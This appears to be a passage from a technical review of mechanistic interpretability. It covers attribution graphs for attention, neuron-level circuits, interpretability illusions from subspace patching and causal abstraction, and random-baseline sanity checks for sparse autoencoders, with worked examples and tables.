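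In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. A head's score for a pair of positions is a product of two linear functions of the residual stream, one for each position. If latents with strengths $f_i$ and directions $v_i$ make up the stream at the position doing the attending, and latents with strengths $g_j$ and directions $u_j$ make up the stream at the other, then

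$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j$$

plus similar terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term belongs to one pair of latents. If $f_i = 2$, $g_j = 3$ and the rest of the term is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues also split each edge among the heads that carry it, so a researcher can see which scores matter for the answer.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the latents for names of aunts and uncles from the attention computation on the earlier "Sally" token, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on about 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to latents that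 mark a correct answer.

The decomposition is exact for the scores, but softmax then normalizes them across positions, so the attention to one token also depends on the scores of the others. A head may attend to a token mainly because something lowered the other scores, and finding that cause still takes manual inspection.

The extension also gives up some of the linearity that transcoders provided. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the gradients then pass through the original MLP blocks again, so edges through these blocks are ordinary local approximations that may hold only for the prompt being studied.

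*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* takes another approach to attention that needs no replacement model or patching. Its method, ACC++, uses a single forward pass to find low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. On the indirect-object task, prompts with different structures produced distinct clusters of circuits, in which the heads received different signals. A graph for one prompt may therefore not represent how the model handles the whole task.

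Attribution graphs also omit latents that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, for instance, latents for familiar names suppress latents that lead the model to say it can't answer. Researchers had to compare prompts with known and unknown names to show this. Error terms also limit what the graphs can explain, because they have no incoming edges and nobody can interpret them. When Haiku refused a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

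### Replications in open models

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published an assessment of the method on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. The assessment is only partly independent because several of the method's inventors helped write it. Several groups had by then reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the small open model Gemma-2-2B activated latents for Texas and then latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

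Some of the structure in a graph may come from the transcoder. Researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition look quite different, with a lookup table of latents for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think that transcoders can break up geometric structures like the helix, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. Each graph also records only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, and does not directly show the general procedure for adding two numbers.

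Their experiments on GPT-2 compared ways of training transcoders, using a replacement score that measures how much of a graph's influence comes from the prompt's tokens instead of from error terms. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than single-layer ones, but not dramatically. They also trained the transcoders further to make the whole replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Evidently, a replacement model can match the original's output more closely without its graph becoming more complete.

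### Back to neurons

Researchers may not need the trained copy that causes so many of these problems. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons did worse than latents in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured them in the wrong place. Those comparisons used the individual numbers in an MLP block's output. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, where each neuron has its own nonlinearity, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

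Arora and colleagues tested this on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the neurons outside the circuit with their average activations. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The attention heads keep running in this test, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. When the team pruned edges instead, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they still needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness.

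They also repeated the example with Dallas and Austin. For this prompt, RelP picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. These matched the groups of latents that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had reported for Haiku. The match is weaker evidence than their interventions, because they selected the neurons by hand and already knew which groups to expect. Changing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

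Working with neurons avoids reconstruction errors and the need to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Transcoder scores are exact, but only for a model that approximates the original. The original MLP blocks are nonlinear, so a neuron's score is again an estimate of what an intervention would do, though researchers can check it by patching the original model.

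Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoders clearly beat neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison used neurons selected by activation size rather than by attribution. But their own quantitative comparison is with sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't settle whether neurons chosen by RelP would match a cross-layer transcoder.

The case for neurons drew much more attention in autumn 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with experiments on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages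 that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what makes a given neuron fire.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

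So whether a neuron has one meaning depends partly on the definition. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata had defined a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also worries that a neuron with a clear meaning on its own could do something quite different in combination with others. Labelling neurons one at a time would miss this, so researchers would still need to trace how neurons interact.

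## Can an intervention succeed and the explanation still be wrong?

When researchers doubt an attribution score, they usually check it with an intervention such as activation patching. A successful intervention is better evidence than a convincing picture because it shows that the activation can affect the output, but it does not show that the model normally uses the activation that way. Researchers call an explanation an interpretability illusion if it looks right or passes a test but does not describe how the model works. The term comes from a study of single neurons that involved no interventions.

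### One neuron with several meanings

A common way to label a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*) tried this on BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the most activating ones began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

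The full experiment used 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They did not know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mix of neurons) or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random samples, so random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Across the datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

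Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, but the topic depends on the dataset. In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, meaning that the word became more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, 23% did. Only 7% showed a trend in both, compared with about 6% expected if the trends were unrelated.

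Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test any label on several datasets. Even a label that holds on every dataset only describes when a neuron is active, so researchers have to change the neuron to find out what it does.

### A patch that opens its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that interventions can produce illusions too. The problem arises when researchers patch only part of an activation. They have a good reason to do this, because a model may store a concept as a direction that runs across many neurons. To patch along a direction, they use a vector $v$ of length 1 and replace only the part of the activation that lies along it:

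$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

Here $a_B$ is the activation on the current prompt and $a_A$ is the activation on the prompt that supplies the new value.

Suppose an activation has two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the output is $y = x_2$. The activation is $(1, 0)$ for one class of prompt and $(-1, 0)$ for the other. The first entry encodes the class, but the output depends only on the second, which is always zero. The model therefore gives $y = 0$ for every prompt and does not use the class.

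We now patch the second class towards the first along the unit vector $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$, which moves $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and changes the output from 0 to 1. Patching the first class towards the second gives $(0, -1)$ and an output of $-1$. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the model reads the class from the direction $(1, 1)$, although $x_2$ never varies in normal use.

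Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $x_1$ causally disconnected, because changing it never affects the output, and a direction like $x_2$ dormant, because it could affect the output but doesn't vary. Patching along either direction alone leaves the output at 0. The direction $(1, 1)$ combines them, so patching along it uses the difference in $x_1$ to change $x_2$, which changes the output. Replacing the whole activation also leaves the output at 0, because it only turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$.

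A better gradient estimate would not reveal the problem. The output here is linear, so attribution patching along $(1, 1)$ would give exactly 1, the true effect of the patch.

Patching along an illusory direction can also have the same effect as patching along a real one. Makelov and colleagues describe a small network that copies its input $x$ to three hidden units as $(x, 0, x)$ and computes $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, so that $y = x$. The signal travels through $h_3$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $(1, 1, 0)$ changes the hidden units to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output to 5. Patching $h_3$ gives the same output, but the patch along $(1, 1, 0)$ leaves $h_3$ unchanged.

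### What happened in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Earlier researchers had found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to attend to the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

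To find a direction for the signal, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They searched once among the neurons of the layer-8 MLP block and once in the residual stream after that layer, then tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

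| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 14% |

The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from the output. Without its disconnected part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect. Patching the whole block slightly helped the model. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, but the test was less exact there. No direction in the stream is disconnected from every later component, so the test removed the part that three of the name-copying heads do not read. The same search therefore found a direction that the model uses in the residual stream and an illusory one in the MLP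 block.

Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones, searched again, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This suggests that the effect depends on the block's position between the heads that send the signal and the heads that read it, rather than on anything the block has learned. They expect similar directions in most MLP blocks between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the block's neurons usually still carry the signal and some combination of them can write to almost any direction in the stream. They support this with theoretical arguments and some measurements, but they demonstrated complete illusions on only two tasks.

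The other task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a single MLP direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the disconnected part of the direction, or patching the whole MLP activation, eliminated the effect.

ROME changes a fact in a model by making a small edit to one MLP block's output matrix. Other researchers had found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and this result helps explain why. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is close to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's score for installing the new fact fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. The edit does change what the model says about the Eiffel Tower, but that doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the fact.

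Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream. Every earlier update at a token position passes through it, so the signal cannot travel around the patch. Besides checking the final output, they recommend removing the disconnected part of a direction and patching again, comparing how much each part varies on ordinary prompts, and tracing which components write to the direction and which read from it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) later added the requirement that a latent's interpretation match its causal role.

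### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that such directions are common but see them as facts about how networks represent information, which a good method should find.

The two-entry example shows why this is hard to settle. Patching along $(1, 1)$ raises the output by 1, and patching along $(1, -1)$ lowers it by 1. One could therefore claim that the model represents the class twice, in directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues had thought this reading unlikely for GPT-2, because the direction appears even with random weights and because every MLP block along the way would need such a cancelling pair. They conceded that this judgement depends on treating heads and MLP blocks as meaningful units. In their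 three-unit network, just rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction look like the real one.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects directions that are clearly correct. In the three-unit network, the correct direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, and the component of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects it is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect.

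However, the patching formula needs a vector of length 1. Rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length restores the full effect, giving an output of 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the formula gives the opposite result. The illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)$ also passes the rescaled test, because this network's output layer depends on only one direction. The example is too small to show whether the test works. Wu and colleagues' general point still holds, since a neuron that a model uses can overlap with disconnected dimensions, and the test may then understate the neuron's effect.

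Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In one of their own studies, the equivalent figure was about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so a component matters if patching it halves the logit difference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues respond that the percentage drop in logit difference can mislead, because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also count as about 50%. They also criticise the experiment on facts for training each direction on a single pair of facts, since such a direction may only insert the other answer.

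The published version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) adds Atticus Geiger, who had also co-written the reply, as an author. It keeps the word "illusion" but notes that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset, which is close to one of the reply's complaints. The remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as an explanation. The MLP direction can be used to control the model, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know how GPT-2 normally picks the name, as the random-weights result shows most clearly.

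Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in their survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, citing the case as a successful edit that fails to identify the natural mechanism. They rate a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence for a mechanism. Stronger evidence includes tests of alternative pathways.

### Matching a random network to an algorithm

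An explanation can also propose a whole algorithm, such as "work out which name occurs twice, then give the other one". Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such claims. The researcher lists the algorithm's intermediate variables and chooses a map from the network's hidden state to their values. The researcher then takes a variable's value from one prompt and inserts it into the run on another, in both the algorithm and the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the map is essentially a rotation, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions in the hidden state.

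The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
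- For every layer and every possible output, some hidden state produces that output.
- The algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table when the hidden state identifies the input. For each input, it can supply the values that the algorithm would compute and, after a swap, choose a hidden state that leads to the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, whatever the network does. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

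The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments included networks that don't. For the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm with one variable, the order of the names, and trained an invertible neural network as the map. This map reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that never learn the task.

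On a smaller task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With non-linear maps, accuracy for two candidate algorithms was nearly perfect in every layer. With linear maps, it fell sharply in the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the variables were no longer there. Accuracy for a third algorithm stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, so training may not find a perfect map even if one exists.

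### What gives the test meaning again

The most common remedy is to restrict the map. If researchers have reason to believe the model stores a concept linearly, they can allow only linear maps, but their result then depends on that belief. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, while an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate from the start. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify the preference. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have partly learned the task.

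Testing the map on new inputs also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another in the indirect-object task, its accuracy was low. Researchers could also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If it scores as well there, a high score on the trained network means little. These checks don't determine how complex a map researchers should allow, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide.

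Requiring a linear map or testing on new inputs would not have caught the illusion in GPT-2, because the MLP direction was linear and Makelov and colleagues had tested it on new names and templates. Their search with random weights did count against it. Researchers also need evidence that the model's ordinary computation passes through the direction.

### A successful edit in place of a plausible picture

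The fault resembles that of the saliency maps that failed in 2018. There, the photograph supplied the outline of a bird that seemed to be evidence about the classifier. In GPT-2, the other prompt supplied the information that changed the answer, and the search found a route for it, so the change seemed to be evidence about the MLP block. An unrestricted map can even supply the algorithm. Tests on networks with random weights exposed the problem each time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists saliency maps and causal abstraction among the methods that can "explain" random networks.

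Researchers still learn more from an edit than from an attribution map. A map that works like an edge detector may show nothing about the model, while a successful edit shows that the model's output can be changed in a certain way. The mistake is to infer that the model normally works this way.

Some interventions are more likely than others to succeed even though the explanation is wrong. Patching a whole attention head carries less risk because it inserts a value the head produces on another prompt, and nobody has searched for a direction that gives the desired answer. DAS does search for such a direction, and it can insert values the model never produces. Tests of attribution graphs fall in between. The latents are trained for reconstruction, not for their effect on one answer, but researchers often push them far below zero, to values they never take in normal use. Lamsiyah and colleagues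 suggest comparing such edits with ones that use naturally occurring values, and with edits of the same size that should have no effect.

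## Do sparse autoencoders do better than randomised baselines?

Fully trained sparse autoencoders usually score higher than versions with random parts, but on several standard measures the difference is small. Tests with random weights had already exposed faults in saliency maps and in searches for causal directions. Researchers have since run similar tests on sparse autoencoders, whose latents now serve as the nodes of many circuits. Some of these tests randomise the language model and others randomise part of the autoencoder, so a small difference does not always mean the same thing.

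### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths $f$, one per latent, and the decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that makes one latent fire, and $v_i$ is the direction that the latent adds back. The function $\sigma$ sets negative strengths to zero. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

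$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active latent, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each activation. BatchTopK spreads the same budget over a batch, so some activations get more latents than others, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

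This loss doesn't measure what a latent means or what later layers do with it. Researchers hope that the latents that minimise it will be meaningful anyway. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that this can work. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One of the researchers scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Anything that scored above 8 seemed quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant the scorer had no hypothesis about what the latent or neuron represented.

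### Four common scores

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar x\|^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and an autoencoder that always outputs the average scores 0. If the squared error averages 3 and the activations have a total variance of 20, the score is 0.85.

An automated explanation score measures how well a short description predicts when a latent fires. A language model writes the description after reading passages that activate the latent. A second model uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that do not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

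Sparse probing checks whether a single latent tracks a known concept. The researcher picks the latent whose average strength differs most between, for example, positive and negative reviews, then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy, where random guessing would give 0.5. Some versions use the best five latents.

Causal editing tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. In the RAVEL benchmark, a successful edit makes the model's output place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language of Paris. A trained mask selects which latents to copy from a prompt about Tokyo. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, averaging about 0.5.

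Explanation scores and sparse probing use only the strengths $f$. The decoder's directions have no direct effect on them.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues adapted the 2018 parameter test for saliency maps in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025; ICLR 2026). They replaced a trained language model with a random one, trained new autoencoders on its activations, and checked whether the scores got worse.

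They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. In the first, they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors. The third was the model before its first training step. They also ran a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the input contained no usable text.

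For each model and layer, Heap and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, allowing 32 to be active at a time. They computed explanation scores for 100 randomly chosen latents. Their main scoring method gives a model passages with some tokens marked, and the model classifies whether the marks fit the latent's description.

The trained and random models had similar scores, especially at the larger sizes, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random models scored relatively low in Pythia-70M. The trained and random models were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control. The results held with ten times as much training data and with different dictionary sizes.

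An experiment on Pythia-1B makes the explanation score look particularly uninformative. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders with only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and only four latents active at a time. These autoencoders reconstructed activations clearly worse than the full-sized ones did, but their explanation scores were about the same.

### Latents for single tokens

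Individual latents help explain the similarity. In one of the random 6.9-billion-parameter models, a latent fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Others fired on "tasks" or "small". Such latents are easy to describe and their firing is easy to predict, so they can score well even though the model has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

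$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally strongly on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed lower and did not show the same rise.

The noise control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. The same problem arose with saliency maps, where fresh random noise did well on a similarity measure. The useful evidence is that only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a high explanation score. These latents responded to many different tokens and still fitted one description.

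Bricken and colleagues found much the same by inspection in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team could not interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores also separated random from trained models in that study, which fits their own finding that the gap between the two was wider in small models.

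Karvonen and colleagues' experiments with transformers trained on chess games gave another contrary result. According to Heap and colleagues, autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They attribute this to the data, since a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas most concepts in language are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, instead connects the large gap to having a formal ground truth. Researchers can check a latent against the position on the board, so a latent for something superficial doesn't score well just for being easy to describe. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet separated them by running equally exact checks on language.

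The replies to Heap and colleagues mostly attributed the result to the scoring. In an online forum thread called *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain automatically, and that an autoencoder trained on a random model would not be expected to find, for example, a latent that tracks position in the text. Another would bet that latents from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. Heap and colleagues largely agree, since they claim only that high average scores do not prove that an autoencoder has found learned computations.

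### What a random network preserves

A random transformer still receives real text, and this weakens the comparison as a test of the autoencoder. Suppose an input vector is a sparse mixture of meaningful directions, $x = \sum_j a_j u_j$, with most $a_j$ equal to zero. A random matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W u_j)$$

The directions have changed but the coefficients $a_j$ are the same, so the mixture is exactly as sparse as before. An autoencoder that recovers the $a_j$ from the output captures a real property of the text.

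Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random MLPs also keep much of this structure despite their nonlinearity, and may add to it. Gaussian noise became easier to reconstruct from a few latents after passing through a random two-layer network. They leave open whether keeping or adding structure matters more in a full transformer.

So the autoencoder may be describing a random network accurately when it produces a latent for "tasks", and the latent's clear meaning is not evidence that the model learned something. Bricken and colleagues suggest also checking how a latent affects the model's output. The autoencoder's training loss does not use these effects, so if they match the latent's description, the match must come from the model. For example, they fixed one latent at a high value and found that the generated text fitted its interpretation. A random network has no sensible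 outputs to test, which is also why Heap and colleagues could not compare how well trained and random models predict text after reconstruction.

### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions $v_i$ throughout training, while the encoder learns normally.
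- The soft-frozen decoder can move each direction, but only while its cosine similarity with the random starting direction is at least 0.8.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random directions that make latents fire, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active latents.

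| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The 0.69 on probing came from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 on editing came from the soft-frozen decoder. The 0.87 on explanations probably also came from the soft-frozen decoder, although the detailed results list it as 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had explanation scores above 0.7.

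The claim that frozen autoencoders match trained ones is also too strong for much of the data. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two 30 times on each measure, across two autoencoder designs, two language models and three layers in total. The trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. The differences are often small, but with only three seeds in each group, a difference has to be fairly consistent to reach significance. At layer 19 of Gemma, the best frozen version of a JumpReLU autoencoder scored 0.74 on probing, and the trained one scored 0.81.

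The scales also make differences look smaller than they are. Chance on probing is 0.5, so the trained autoencoder in the table is 0.22 above chance and the frozen encoder 0.14. On editing, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is not far above the score for doing nothing. One baseline on Llama-3-8B failed, with an explained variance of zero and probing at exactly chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Close editing scores on that model are therefore weak evidence about the baselines, because the trained autoencoder hardly beat a failed one.

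### What each test leaves in place

The 2018 tests and the newer ones all replace something with a random version, but they leave different things intact.

| Test | Random part | Real or trained part |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, parameter test (2018) | The classifier's weights | The image |
| Saliency maps, label test (2018) | The link between images and labels | The images, and training on the shuffled labels |
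| Bricken and colleagues | The language model's weights, by shuffling | The text, and a newly trained autoencoder |
| Heap and colleagues, random models | The language model's weights, with or without the embeddings | The text, and a newly trained autoencoder |
| Heap and colleagues, noise control | The vector for each token at each occurrence | The language model's weights, and a newly trained autoencoder |
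| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen decoder | The directions that latents add back | The language model and the encoder |
| Korznikov and colleagues, soft-frozen decoder | The starting directions of the decoder | The language model, the encoder and limited changes to the decoder |
| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | The directions that make latents fire | The language model, the thresholds and the decoder |

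In the 2018 parameter test, nothing learned remained once the whole classifier was randomised. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines are only partly random, because each keeps the trained language model and trains part of the autoencoder. A good baseline score therefore shows that the autoencoder can reach that score without training the frozen part, but the trained part may still have learned something.

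This matters most for the frozen decoder, because its encoder can still learn when each latent fires, and probing and explanation scores depend only on when latents fire. With 73,728 random directions to choose from, the encoder can also assign a direction to the kind of text whose activations lie near it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism but do not claim to have confirmed it. They also drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions were not wholly random. They chose this distribution because it gave better results than uniform directions, with explained variance of 0.57 instead of 0.43 and a probing score of 0.69 instead of 0.67.

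### How much room a cosine of 0.8 leaves

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder cannot have learned the model's true features, because the chance that any given true direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with one of the 73,728 random starting directions is below 1 in $10^{315}$. The calculation is right, but it only rules out a very close match between the decoder and the feature.

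Let $u$ be a latent's starting direction and $w$ a true feature direction at right angles to it. The decoder may move to

$$v = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,w$$

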